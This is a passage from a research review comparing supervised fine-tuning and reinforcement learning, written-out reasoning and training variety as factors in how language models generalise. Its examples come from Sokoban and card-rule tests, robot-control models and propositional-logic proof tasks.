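| Sokoban: training | Training commands | Renamed commands | Larger grid, more boxes, or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 30 |
| SFT, answers, varied names | 91 / 91 | 88 / 88 | 32 / 26 |
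| SFT, reasoning | 100 / 99 | 58 / 32 | 46 / 47 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied names | 100 / 99 | 98 / 96 | 57 / 52 |
| RL, reasoning | 90 / 43 | 67 / 19 | 27 / 8 |

Variety in training helped more than reasoning examples when the commands in Sokoban were renamed. Renaming leaves the puzzle unchanged, and the model only has to look up what to call each move. Llama, trained on reasoning examples with fixed names, still passed 32% of the fake tests, which means that it often reasoned and then gave the old command anyway.

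Variety alone added only one point for Qwen and six for Llama on Chu and colleagues' card rule, although the researchers say that it resolves the failures Chu and colleagues had reported. Reasoning alone raised both models to 86%. The varied training rules gave face cards values such as 7, 8 and 9, so numbers above 10 remained unfamiliar. Models trained on answers alone also failed almost completely on the numbers from 14 to 19, where no rule had changed. The original card test therefore measures how well models handle unfamiliar arithmetic at least as much as whether they attend to the rule.

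The pattern was the same on harder tasks. Variety without reasoning did not improve scores on card games with larger numbers or a fifth card, and it slightly lowered them on harder Sokoban puzzles. Reasoning helped on both games, though much less on five-card hands, where no method scored above 37%. In Sokoban, adding variety to reasoning raised scores by a further 11 points for Qwen and about four for Llama.

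### Method, reasoning and variety

These results make it doubtful that RL deserves most of the credit it first received. When both methods used reasoning and a single rule, SFT beat RL by six to ten points on the original card-rule change. With Qwen, RL did better on renamed Sokoban commands, scoring 67% to SFT's 58%. Llama's RL run solved only 43% of puzzles under the training commands, so its low scores elsewhere are mostly due to unsuccessful training.

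But the SFT models learned from reasoning examples generated by a model trained with RL. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, with RL on each task, then sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the correct ones. SFT could then pass on a way of solving the problem that RL had already strengthened in Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that a model can acquire robust behaviour by imitation, but it doesn't show that developers could have achieved the same result without RL.

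The choice of teacher also affects the estimated effect of reasoning. The answer-only examples came from solvers that search for a solution, so switching to reasoning examples changed both the source and the content of the training data. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models trained with reasoning also used it in the test. Lin and colleagues reported results for the saved copy of each model with the best average across the tests, including the changed-rule ones. Given how much scores moved during training in Jin and colleagues' runs, all of these figures are probably somewhat higher than a developer would get without seeing the tests.

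Like SFT, RL on unvarying prompts can make a model less robust. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained models to answer questions about images, then changed the prompt template but not the questions. The change lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by an average of 2.9 points over seven tests after RL with one template, and by 1.1 points after RL with five. It barely affected the model before RL. These drops are small, and rewording a prompt is a far milder change than a new card rule.

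Some researchers still attribute part of the problem to SFT's objective. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that the objective contains a poor implicit reward. SFT raises the logarithm of each example token's probability *p*, and the slope of that logarithm is 1/*p*, so tokens that the model considers unlikely affect its training very strongly. Multiplying each token's loss term by *p* cancels this effect, and this one-line change beat standard SFT on several difficult benchmarks. Lin and colleagues instead penalised the model for drifting from its starting state. This helped with renamed Sokoban commands in some runs, but no setting scored above 10% on the original changed card rule.

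SFT also often trains on less data than RL, with only one example per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT as many attempts as RL had used, all with reasoning, and SFT then generalized from mathematics to other subjects about as well as RL. They didn't test whether this holds when the rules change. They also found that larger datasets include more of the rare solution methods, so variety may explain some of the apparent effect of quantity.

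The following comparisons come closest to changing only one of the three factors.

| What changes | What stays the same | Comparison | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | No free-form reasoning, one rule | Chu and colleagues: SFT and RL | RL includes retries and feedback |
| Training method | Reasoning, one rule | Lin and colleagues: SFT and RL | SFT learns from a newer, RL-trained model |
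| Reasoning | SFT, same degree of variety | Lin and colleagues: answers and worked examples | Source of the examples |
| Variety | SFT, same use of reasoning | Lin and colleagues: one rule and many | No obvious one |
| Variety | RL | Tang and colleagues: one template and five | Wording varies, but the rules don't |

None of these studies trained an RL model on varied card rules. Such a model would be the fair comparison for SFT with both reasoning and variety, which scored best in almost every column. Lin and colleagues also had no RL model that answered without reasoning, so we can't tell from their results how much RL's performance depended on its reasoning.

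## Robots guided by a model that reasons before each instruction

In most of the experiments so far, the models trained with reasoning also wrote out their reasoning during the test, so their advantage could have come from the training or from the writing. Robotics researchers have a practical reason to find out which, because generating several hundred tokens before every move makes a robot arm slow, and the robot could skip that step if training on reasoning is enough.

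Their experiments have found both effects, in widely varying proportions. The most detailed experiment is in *R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Removing a trained model's reasoning reduced its performance far more on tasks it had practised than on new ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning matters mainly for generalisation.

### The same robot data, with and without reasoning

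A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. If developers train one on recordings of a robot at work, it can learn to output the robot's movements as tokens. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added reasoning to this training. They used other models to label 60,000 recorded demonstrations with a plan, the current step, the direction of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects in the image. Their seven-billion-parameter model learned to write these labels, about 350 tokens, before the seven tokens of each action.

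For comparison, a direct model started from the same network and used the same recordings but did not reason. On a real arm, the reasoning model succeeded in 66% of trials and the direct model in 44%. From an unfamiliar camera angle, the figures were 64% and 30%, drops of two and 14 percentage points. A third model, which reasoned only about the steps of the task and not about positions or movements, succeeded in 48% of trials from each angle.

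The reasoning model used reasoning in both training and testing, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers did show that the reasoning text affects what the arm does. When a person interrupted with a correction and a chatbot wrote it into the reasoning, success on the hardest tasks rose well above the 32% the model achieved alone. But the correction also gave the model information that its own reasoning could not have supplied.

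Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment with empty "thinking tokens" described earlier, tested three explanations for such gains. Training on reasoning might improve the network's internal representations, which are the features it extracts from camera images. It might act as a curriculum, where easier problems prepare the network for the hard problem of turning an image into a movement. Or the extra tokens might simply add computation. The simulated tests used LIBERO, a set of household tasks for a robot arm. The scores below are success rates.

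| Version | Explanation it tests | Reasoning at test | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering throughout | Baseline | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full reasoning | All three together | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning missing from some training examples | Representation | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Training on reasoning first, then on actions | Representation | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
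| Separate reasoning and action examples, mixed | Representation | No | 69.3% | – |
| Reasoning supplied as input in training, never predicted | Curriculum | No | 70.3% | – |
| Empty tokens | Computation | Empty tokens only | 63.4–63.9% | – |

Adding empty tokens made the robot perform worse, which suggests that extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning, at least for this model of about a billion parameters. In simulation, learning to predict the reasoning during training accounted for practically the whole gain, since the robot did as well without writing anything at test time. On the real arm, the same kind of training raised success by about 10 points, and writing the reasoning at test time added another 17. The standard errors for the real arm are between four and five points, so this split is approximate.

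Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks were so alike that their reasoning hardly varied and the network could absorb it, whereas the real robot's training data covered thousands of tasks. That is plausible, but written reasoning still didn't help in simulation when the researchers moved the objects and added distracting ones. The robot scored 68.2% with it and 69.1% without it. On the real arm, written reasoning helped even with familiar tasks. The robot put a spoon or carrot in its place 92% of the time with written reasoning and 67% without it, although there were few trials.

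### Steering a robot with instructions

Wu and colleagues use two models. The first, Qwen3.5-4B, is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Given a view of the scene, it reasons in ordinary sentences and outputs a short instruction, such as "move the blue cube right". The second model turns the instruction into movements and stays fixed, so a difference between two versions of the system must come from the instructions.

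The robot is a simulated rod that pushes eight coloured blocks around a table, and each attempt allows 20 instructions. The researchers designed 14 tasks. Six appear in both stages of training, including making a V and clearing a quarter of the board. Three more, including an upside-down V, appear only in the later stage. The model never trains on the remaining five: a diagonal line, a rectangle, an upside-down L, clearing half the board, and placing one block midway between two others.

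The first stage is SFT on the reasoning and instructions that Gemini 3 Flash, a larger Google model, produced while steering the same robot, including in failed attempts. The second stage is RL without a moving robot. The model sees one moment from a recorded attempt, reasons, and gives an instruction. A judge model then scores how well that instruction matches Gemini's. The baseline, called imitation here, is trained by SFT on Gemini's instructions from all nine training tasks and never reasons.

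Two other versions use reasoning only in training. One trains on Gemini's reasoning first and then learns to imitate the instructions, while the other trains on a mix of both. During the test, both versions give instructions without reasoning first.

The table shows computed averages of the published success rates, with each task weighted equally.

| Computed average, % | Six tasks in both stages | Three tasks in RL stage only | Five held-out tasks |
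|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct | 16.9 | 13.5 | 24.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning | 21.7 | 13.0 | 27.7 |
| Imitation | 50.3 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Imitation after training on reasoning | 51.3 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| Imitation mixed with reasoning examples | 49.7 | 32.3 | 33.8 |
| Full method | 55.3 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Full method, reasoning cut at 100 tokens | 52.0 | 35.1 | 39.1 |
| Full method, reasoning cut at 50 tokens | 43.1 | 19.8 | 35.2 |
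| Full method, reasoning removed | 37.5 | 15.7 | 35.6 |

The full method beat imitation on all five held-out tasks, by 8.3 points on average. Its lead was 5.0 points on the six tasks used in both training stages and 3.4 on the three used in the RL stage. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method's main advantage is in generalisation. On the held-out tasks, adding reasoning to the training data without using it at test time improved imitation by a little over two points. That leaves about six points to be explained by reasoning at test time, RL, or the two combined.

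The comparison can't show how many of those six points come from reasoning and how many from the training method, because both changed. Imitation used SFT alone, while the full method ended with RL, which can by itself affect performance under changed conditions, as in the card games. The comparison lacks a model trained with RL to give instructions without reasoning first.

Wu and colleagues trained two versions by SFT alone on the earlier stage's data, one with Gemini's reasoning and one without. On the six tasks in that data, the reasoning version scored 43.0% and the direct version 42.1%. On the held-out tasks, they averaged 34.9% and 29.3%. This fits the claim about generalisation, but about 70% of the held-out gap comes from the diagonal-line task, where the reasoning version scored 37.8% and the direct version 18.2%. The starting model already scored higher on that task with reasoning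 (34.6%) than without (23.8%), so part of the gap existed before training. Another part arose because the direct version got worse.

The paper reports starting scores in both modes, which Liu and colleagues' study of text worlds lacked, so retention can also be measured. On average, both imitation and the full method improved on the held-out tasks. Much of that improvement came from clearing half the board, which closely resembles the practised task of clearing a quarter. On the other four held-out tasks, imitation fell from a computed average of 26.3% to 22.1%, while the full method rose from 27.8% to 31.3%. On those four tasks, the reasoning model held up better relative to its own starting score, though RL may explain part of the difference.

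### Cutting the reasoning short

The last four rows of the table all use the same trained network, so they isolate the effect of reasoning at test time. The researchers let the network reason in full, stopped its reasoning after 100 or 50 tokens, or had it give its instruction without reasoning.

Stopping the model at 100 tokens did little harm. Its responses in a sample of 30 scenes averaged about 700 characters, or very roughly 150 tokens, so this cut left most of the reasoning intact. Stopping at 50 tokens removed most of the benefit. In one example in the paper, the model first restates the goal and locates some of the blocks, and decides which block to move only at the end, so a cut at 50 tokens would have come before the decision.

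Limiting the reasoning had the largest effect on the V. Success fell from 69.2% with full reasoning to 59.4% at 100 tokens, 26.6% at 50 and 20.3% with none. The starting model, answering directly, had scored 22.8%, so without reasoning the trained model was no better at making a V than before training. Any of the three blocks can take any position in the V, and a model that doesn't work out an arrangement first may keep switching between arrangements.

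Removing the reasoning lowered success by 17.8 points on the six tasks from both stages and 22.7 points on the three from the RL stage, but by only 4.3 points on the held-out tasks. The V task explains only part of this difference, since the other five tasks in its group still lost 11.6 points on average. Low held-out scores left less room to fall, but they don't explain the difference either, because the held-out loss was also smaller as a share of the full method's success, at 11% compared with 32% on the six tasks and 59% on the three.

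The same subtraction for the starting model shows what training changed.

| Points gained by reasoning at test | Six tasks in both stages | Three tasks in RL stage only | Five held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8 | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| After the full method | 17.8 | 22.7 | 4.3 |

Training made the written reasoning much more useful on the tasks used in training, but hardly more useful on others. The model seems to have learned how to reason about particular arrangements of blocks, and relatively little about reasoning through new ones.

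Reasoning still isn't necessary for the practised tasks, since imitation reached 50.3% on the first six without it. A model trained to give instructions directly can do these tasks, but one that has always reasoned first depends on its reasoning. Removing the reasoning measures this dependence, while the comparison with imitation tests whether a model could have learned the tasks through other training. On the held-out tasks, the full method without its reasoning still scored 35.6%, four points above imitation, so it kept about half of its 8.3-point lead.

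The removal test probably overstates the value of the text, for two reasons. One is the unfamiliar format discussed in the first section. RL had actively discouraged short responses by adding this penalty to the reward for any response of *n* words, where *n* is below 80:

penalty = log₂(*n* / 80), but never lower than −1

The penalty for 40 words or fewer is a full point, which cancels the reward for a perfect instruction. Training therefore discouraged the model from answering directly, which the test then required it to do.

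The other reason is that the reasoning also serves as memory. At each step, the model's input includes its whole previous response, including any notes on the plan and the progress made. If the next step receives only a shortened response, as this design implies, the cut removes those notes as well as the new thinking. Gemini did five to six points better on two of the tasks with such notes than without them. But both problems apply to every group of tasks, so neither easily explains why the loss was so much smaller on the held-out tasks.

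Training also improved the model's spatial perception when it answered directly, without writing out any reasoning first. Accuracy on questions about which way one object lay from another rose from 39.3% in the starting model to 59.3% in the fully trained one. On questions about the nearest or farthest block, it rose from 29.3% to 52.5%. Most of the improvement came from the SFT stage, but the researchers didn't test the imitation model on these questions, so seeing many pictures of the table may have been enough to produce it.

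They also tested their method on a simulated pair of arms that pack groceries into trays. The starting model already reasoned well enough on this task for them to skip SFT and start with RL. On 12 packing goals that were not in the training data, the RL model with reasoning succeeded in 47.9% of attempts and imitation in 38.0%. The starting model succeeded in 23.3% with reasoning and 19.7% without. Imitation did much better on one goal, removing a soup can to make room for two other items, where it succeeded in 44% of attempts and the reasoning model in about 11%. As with the blocks, the models in the main comparison differ in both reasoning and training method.

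### Reasoning about how to move

The content of the reasoning may matter as much as when the model writes it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a study led by Xiaomi Robotics, tested different kinds of reasoning separately on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar objects, instructions and textures. A model without reasoning succeeded in 19.0% of attempts.

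| Content of the reasoning | Change in success, points |
|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 |
| Plan | −0.8 |
| Current step | −0.6 |
| General explanation | −1.0 |
| Direction of movement | +4.1 |
| Path across the image | +4.8 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 |
| Movement and explanation | +5.2 |
| All eight kinds | +8.2 |

Goals and plans did not help by themselves, and seem to have helped only when combined with a description of how to move. Zawalski and colleagues likewise found that their robot did much better when its reasoning included movements and positions as well as steps.

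The labels also have to be accurate. Those in VLABench came from the simulator, which has the exact position of every object. For real recordings, the researchers used automatic detectors, whose boxes shift between nearly identical frames. Pre-training on such labels lowered success by 5.6 points for gripper positions and 6.1 for boxes. Leaving reasoning out of some training examples reduced these losses to 0.8 and 1.0 points. Adding more data didn't solve the problem. After pre-training on four labelled datasets, a model that produced reasoning and then actions scored 1.6 to 3.6 points lower on all nine tests than it did with no pre-training.

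The final model, ERVLA, therefore learns from reasoning but acts without writing any out. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks, it scored 86.9%, against 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. On VLABench, it scored 53.2% and the other version 40.9%. The conclusion that reasoning must be reliable and relevant to action thus applies mainly to the reasoning used in training. ERVLA's scores are strong evidence that training on reasoning can improve a robot that never reasons at test time, including under changed conditions. They don't show that the benefit is specific to those conditions. On VLABench, the gain was larger on the familiar tasks (17.1 points) than on the four sets of changed ones (a computed average of 11.2 points).

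Wu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from reasoning used only in training. The amount of data may explain some of the difference, since ERVLA's training data contained almost a million labelled recordings and Wu and colleagues had about 1,500 attempts with reasoning. The two kinds of reasoning also differ. A movement or a path is almost the action itself, so a network that can predict it has nearly solved the problem. Which block should form the point of a V depends on the current state of the table, so the model has to redo that reasoning as the blocks move. When Wu and colleagues added coordinates of the robot and the blocks to their reasoning examples, performance fell slightly.

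### Less thinking before each move

Much larger models can now control a robot arm without a separate model to carry out their instructions. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B by RL alone. In each round, the model receives camera images, reasons, and specifies how far to move and turn the gripper, and ordinary control software then carries out the move. The reward is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise. Training raised its success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%.

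The model has a setting for how long it reasons. The researchers ran all of the RL at a high setting but also tested the trained model at a low one.

| LIBERO tasks | High effort | Low effort | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 85.8% | 30.4% | 35% |
| Different objects | 97.0% | 35.9% | 37% |
| Different goals | 61.4% | 18.9% | 31% |
| Long tasks | 53.2% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Average | 74.4% | 21.9% | 29% |

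At low effort, the model wrote about 860 tokens of reasoning per round, down from 3,230, and its success rate fell by more than two-thirds. The drop was largest on long tasks, perhaps because a single bad move can ruin a long sequence of good ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the model's ability on LIBERO comes from reasoning at length before each move.

That is a fair description of this model, with some of the same reservations as before. The model was not trained at low effort during this training. Low effort still means hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so the test compares more reasoning with less. The trained model's 21.9% at low effort is also far above the starting model's 1.6% at high effort, so it had evidently learned a good deal that it could use with much less reasoning.

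The low-effort test used tasks from training, and only high effort was tested on changed tasks, so these results don't show whether long reasoning matters more or less when the tasks change. Tang and colleagues compared their model with π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro, which alters the LIBERO tasks in several ways. π0.5, a robot model, had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

| LIBERO-Pro change | Reasoning model | π0.5 |
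|---|---|---|
| New task in a familiar scene | 57.4% | 0.75% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 73.3% | 95.8% |
| Objects with a new appearance | 60.2% | 96.0% |

π0.5 did better when the correct motion stayed the same and far worse when it had to change. In a familiar scene, it tended to carry out the task it had learned there, whatever the new instruction was. These scores are weak evidence about reasoning, because the two models also differ in design, starting network and training method. Tang and colleagues trained no model without reasoning.

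Their model's skills did carry over to other robots. The model practised two tasks in simulation, picking up an object and lining up blocks, and then attempted them on a different, real robot with two arms. With no training on real robots, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the starting model succeeded in none. A version trained only on LIBERO, which includes neither task, succeeded in seven.

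Transfer was much weaker on the full RoboDojo benchmark, the source of those two tasks. The model succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on tasks it had practised. In 370 attempts it reached its input limit of 256,000 tokens, which has to cover the images and text from every earlier round. Long reasoning helps the model choose its next move, but it also leaves less room for later rounds.

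Robot training did not measurably harm the model's other abilities. Tang and colleagues gave the model the same questions before and after robot training, drawn from nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and image understanding. The average score fell from 81.64 to 81.49, and the 95% interval for the change included zero on every benchmark. The largest drop was two points, on questions about images for robotics, with an interval from −6.2 to +2.2, so a modest loss there is still possible.

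Retention was much better here than for the text-world agents, but reasoning is only one possible cause. This model is more than three times as large as the one behind those agents, and its benchmarks test general knowledge and skills, whereas the agents had to act in other worlds. Both the starting and final models were also tested with thinking on, so the scores would not show a loss that appears only when the model answers directly.

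## Logic problems that need longer proofs than those in training

The robot model that reasoned at length often used up its input limit before it finished a task. A similar difficulty arises in logic, where researchers can count the steps a problem takes. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on statements with short proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones. Writing a proof before answering helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but answering directly did better, by up to 50 percentage points, when the statements varied little and the proofs were long. The experiment controlled which problems each model had practised, unlike tests that give hard puzzles to models that are already trained.

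### True or false, with or without a proof

The team's dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic. These statements combine variables such as *p* and *q* using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). A statement counts as true if it holds for all truth values of its variables. For example, *p* → (*p* ∨ *q*) is true, but *p* → *q* is false because it fails when *p* is true and *q* is false.

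Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The proof alternates between commands and the goals that remain after each one. A search program produced these proofs by trying options in a fixed order, and the text includes its dead ends. For a false statement, the "proof" is the record of a search that ran out of options.

The proof models learned by SFT to write this whole record and then answer true or false. The direct models learned from the same statements to answer immediately. Both kinds started from the same pre-trained models in the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Training used statements with proofs up to the median length, and the test used statements with longer proofs. An attempt that reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer counted as wrong. Both kinds of model did well on new statements with proofs no longer than those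 in training, so the extra length caused the trouble.

### Depth and breadth

The depth of a problem is the number of distinct proof states between the statement and the answer, including those in dead ends. The breadth of a group of problems is the number of different statements of a given size. Two statements count as the same if they differ only in their variable names or in how a series of "ands" or "ors" is grouped or ordered.

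PITA has four groups of statements, called splits.

| Split | What the statements contain | Number | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Any mix of "and", "or" and "implies" | 3.6 million | Broadest, shallow |
| IMPLY | "Implies" only | 11 million | Broad, shallow |
| OR | One variable, then a list of variables joined by "or" | 8.7 million | Narrowest, deeper |
| PHP | Pigeons and holes | 51,000 | Narrow, deepest |

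The paper's title compares the broad, shallow splits to a round loaf and the deep, narrow ones to a baguette.

PHP stands for the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. The PHP statements are variations on this, in which each pigeon can use only some of the holes. If *p*₁₃ means that pigeon 1 is in hole 3, one of them reads

(*p*₁₁ ∨ *p*₁₃) ∧ *p*₂₃ → (*p*₁₂ ∧ *p*₂₂) ∨ (*p*₁₃ ∧ *p*₂₃)

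In words, the problem is whether pigeons 1 and 2 must share hole 2 or hole 3 if pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3 and pigeon 2 is in hole 3. They need not, because pigeon 1 could be in hole 1. A proof search has to work through such cases one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

### Where proofs helped and where they hurt

The table shows results on the longer problems for Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, or seven billion for PHP. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's scores on true and on false statements, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. The table gives a range of scores for the proof models because the saved results don't record which of the unanswered statements were true.

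| Split | Direct, accuracy | Proof, accuracy | Proof, no answer | Direct, balanced | Proof, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% | 79.7% | 87.9–88.9% |
| IMPLY | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% | 59.1% | 66.6–69.6% |
| OR | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 96.2–97.1% |
| PHP | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% | 90.5% | 33.8–59.4% |

Based on these averages, the PHP gap is about 47 points, and the paper describes it as up to 50. The Gemma and Llama models showed the same reversal between broad and deep splits.

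The 42-point advantage of proofs on IMPLY is misleading because the cutoff by proof length also changed the mix of answers. In balanced accuracy, the advantage shrinks to between 7.5 and 10.5 points. In training, 99.0% of IMPLY statements were true, compared with 14.3% in the test, probably because refuting a statement takes an exhaustive search, which makes for a long record. The direct model had mostly learned to answer "true" and recognised only 27% of the false statements. The proof model was much less biased towards the usual training answer, which is a useful kind of robustness but doesn't show that it can carry out longer proofs.

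On PHP, the direct model correctly classified every true statement and 81% of the false ones, so the mix of true and false answers doesn't explain the result. Always answering "false" would have scored 86.8%, slightly more than the direct model did.

A better reason to doubt that the direct model solved harder problems is how the PHP statements were made. Tong and colleagues produced all 51,000 from just 36 sets of conditions by changing the brackets. Regrouping a series of "ands" or "ors" can change the length of the search but not the answer. If versions of the same conditions fell on both sides of the length cutoff, which seems likely, the direct model could have answered many test statements by remembering which conditions were true. The proof model still had to write out a longer search than any in its training.

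The OR split also has a shortcut: a model that answers directly only has to check whether the first variable appears again in the list. The proof instead opens the brackets one pair at a time, which takes more than 20 steps in one printed example. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) makes the general point that a valid proof can include steps the problem doesn't require. Depth in PITA therefore measures the length of one procedure. The results on the deep splits show that a long procedure can do worse than a shorter route, but they provide little evidence about deep problems that have no shorter route.

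### Proofs that never end

The proof model gave no answer to about half of the PHP statements. The average scores imply that it was right on roughly 72% of the statements it did answer. If it had finished every proof and been right at that rate, it would have trailed the direct model by about 11 points instead of 47. The unfinished problems were probably harder, so this estimate may overstate how much finishing would help. On OR, unfinished proofs account for 3.0 of the 3.4 points the proof model lost.

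In one PHP example from the paper, the model's output matched the correct record for several thousand tokens, then gave a proof state the number 100 instead of 59. After that, the output diverged from the record and was still going when it reached the limit. SFT on correct records gives the model no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. The dead ends in the training text don't provide this practice either, because the search program always returned from them correctly.

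Even finished proofs were often wrong. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check the output of one seven-billion-parameter model per split, on 100 statements each. On FULL, the model gave 86 correct answers, and Lean accepted every step in 72 of them. On IMPLY, where writing a proof seemed to help most, the model gave 59 correct answers, but Lean accepted every step in only 23. On PHP, the model labelled 15 statements true but gave no valid proof for any of them.

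The team also tested whether training on proofs would be enough even if the model didn't write one before answering, as it was for the robot model ERVLA. They took models already trained on proofs, then trained some to answer directly and gave others more training on proofs, using about the same number of tokens for each group.

| Median accuracy | Then trained to answer directly | Then trained on more proofs |
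|---|---|---|
| FULL | 69.0% | 82.0% |
| IMPLY | 30.0% | 57.0% |
| OR | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| PHP (half a billion parameters) | 48.0% | 2.0% |

The models still did better on the broad splits when they wrote the proof at test time. Each condition had only four or five runs, and the PHP scores varied widely between runs.

### A smaller task with exact scalings

To see whether this reversal was peculiar to PITA, the researchers built a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has *B* chains (the breadth) of *D* symbols each (the depth), and each symbol in a chain leads to the next. A network gets two symbols and must decide whether the first leads to the second, directly or through others. In training, the two symbols are at most a fixed distance apart, and in the test they are further apart. Pairs with the answer "no" come from different chains.

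The network has one layer and represents each symbol as a list of *H* random numbers, where *H* is the network's width. The direct version answers from the two symbols alone. The reasoning version first lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain.

| | Direct answering | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy beyond the training distance, as breadth grows | Falls as *B*⁻² | Stays flat |
| Greatest depth the network can learn | Grows as *H* | Grows as √*H* |
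| Greatest breadth the network can learn | Grows as *H*² | Grows as *H*² |

For example, suppose the direct network gets 40% of the longer-distance questions right with 50 chains. Doubling the breadth to 100 chains would cut its accuracy by three quarters, to 10%, and doubling the breadth again would cut it to 2.5%. The reasoning network's accuracy would stay the same.

If each version can learn chains of at most 20 symbols at width 100, doubling the width to 200 raises the limit to 40 symbols for direct answering but only to about 28 for reasoning. Reasoning would need a width of 400 to reach 40. With either method, doubling the width lets the network learn four times as many chains.

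The direct network does badly with many chains because it learns a shortcut. Each symbol can form a "no" pair with symbols from *B* − 1 other chains, and every such example pushes the network's scores down. Tong and colleagues assume that this push, β, grows in proportion to *B*. No training example pushes up the scores of distant symbols in the same chain, so the network wrongly calls them unrelated. If their scores average −β and have variance σ², a standard inequality limits the share that still come out above zero:

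share above zero ≤ σ² / (σ² + β²)

With σ = 1, the limit is about 1% when β is 10 and about 0.25% when β is 20. The researchers call this a rough estimate, but the accuracy they measured fell at close to this rate, especially at long distances.

The reasoning network avoids the shortcut because its list always includes the whole chain. The network ignores the order of its input, so once the full list follows a pair, a distant pair looks the same to it as a nearby one. If it has learned the training examples perfectly, it will also get the distant pairs right. This benefit depends heavily on the list's format, and generalisation was much worse when the list stopped as soon as it reached the first symbol.

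Listing the chain dilutes the signal. The network in effect averages all *L* symbols in its input, and a "yes" differs from a "no" only in that the first symbol occurs twice. Over random symbols, each of the *H* numbers in that average has a variance of 1/*L* if the answer is no and (*L* + 2)/*L*² if it is yes. With 50 symbols these are 0.0200 and 0.0208, a difference of 4%. With 100 symbols the difference is only 2%. Each number gives one noisy reading of the variance, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many readings, so the learnable depth grows only with the square root of the width.

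The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, offers dilution as the reason long reasoning hurts. This explanation fits the small task better than PITA. The analysis assumes that the network gets a correct list, so it doesn't cover proofs that never end. It also describes a limit on what a network can learn in training, whereas the PITA models had learned the shorter proofs well and failed on longer ones. The paper itself is more cautious and says the two tasks may involve different mechanisms.

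### Models trained on their own reasoning

Tong and colleagues note several limits to their study: the models learned by SFT from one fixed proof per statement, the proofs were in a formal language, and only two answers were possible. In principle, RL could help with runaway proofs, because a model that develops its own reasoning may find a shorter method, and an attempt that never reaches an answer earns no reward.

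In the RL experiment closest to PITA, models trained on deeper problems stayed accurate at greater depths, but they still had a limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, gave Qwen3-4B facts and rules in plain English and four possible conclusions, only one of which followed. They rewarded correct answers and left the reasoning to the model. Each conclusion had at most one derivation, so alternative proofs couldn't make a problem's depth misleading. Even the two models trained on the deepest problems, up to 12 and 14 steps, did little better than guessing at about three times their training depth.

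The number of RL steps needed to reach 90% accuracy also grew as a power of the proof depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for simple if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as many steps for the if-then rules and six times as many for the richest logic.

How far the reasoning extends also depends on whether the training data includes easy problems. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations, again rewarding only the final answer and its format. They then tested the model on problems of complexity 15.

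| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems up to difficulty 10 did far better at difficulty 15 than the model trained only on problems of difficulty 15. The researchers' theory explains this for a simplified network that follows a chain to its end. Without easy problems, the useful training signal shrinks exponentially as the chains get longer, so the network barely changes. They also proved, under standard assumptions, that no network of fixed depth can solve this chain task for all lengths by answering immediately. Direct answering has no shortcut here, unlike in the OR split.

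Gradually making the training problems harder can also help. In one of Wang and colleagues' logics, this lowered the exponent for training compute from 2.36, when training used only the deepest problems, to 1.33. *h1* (2025) likewise reports large improvements on long problems after RL on chains of short ones, with the chains growing longer during training.

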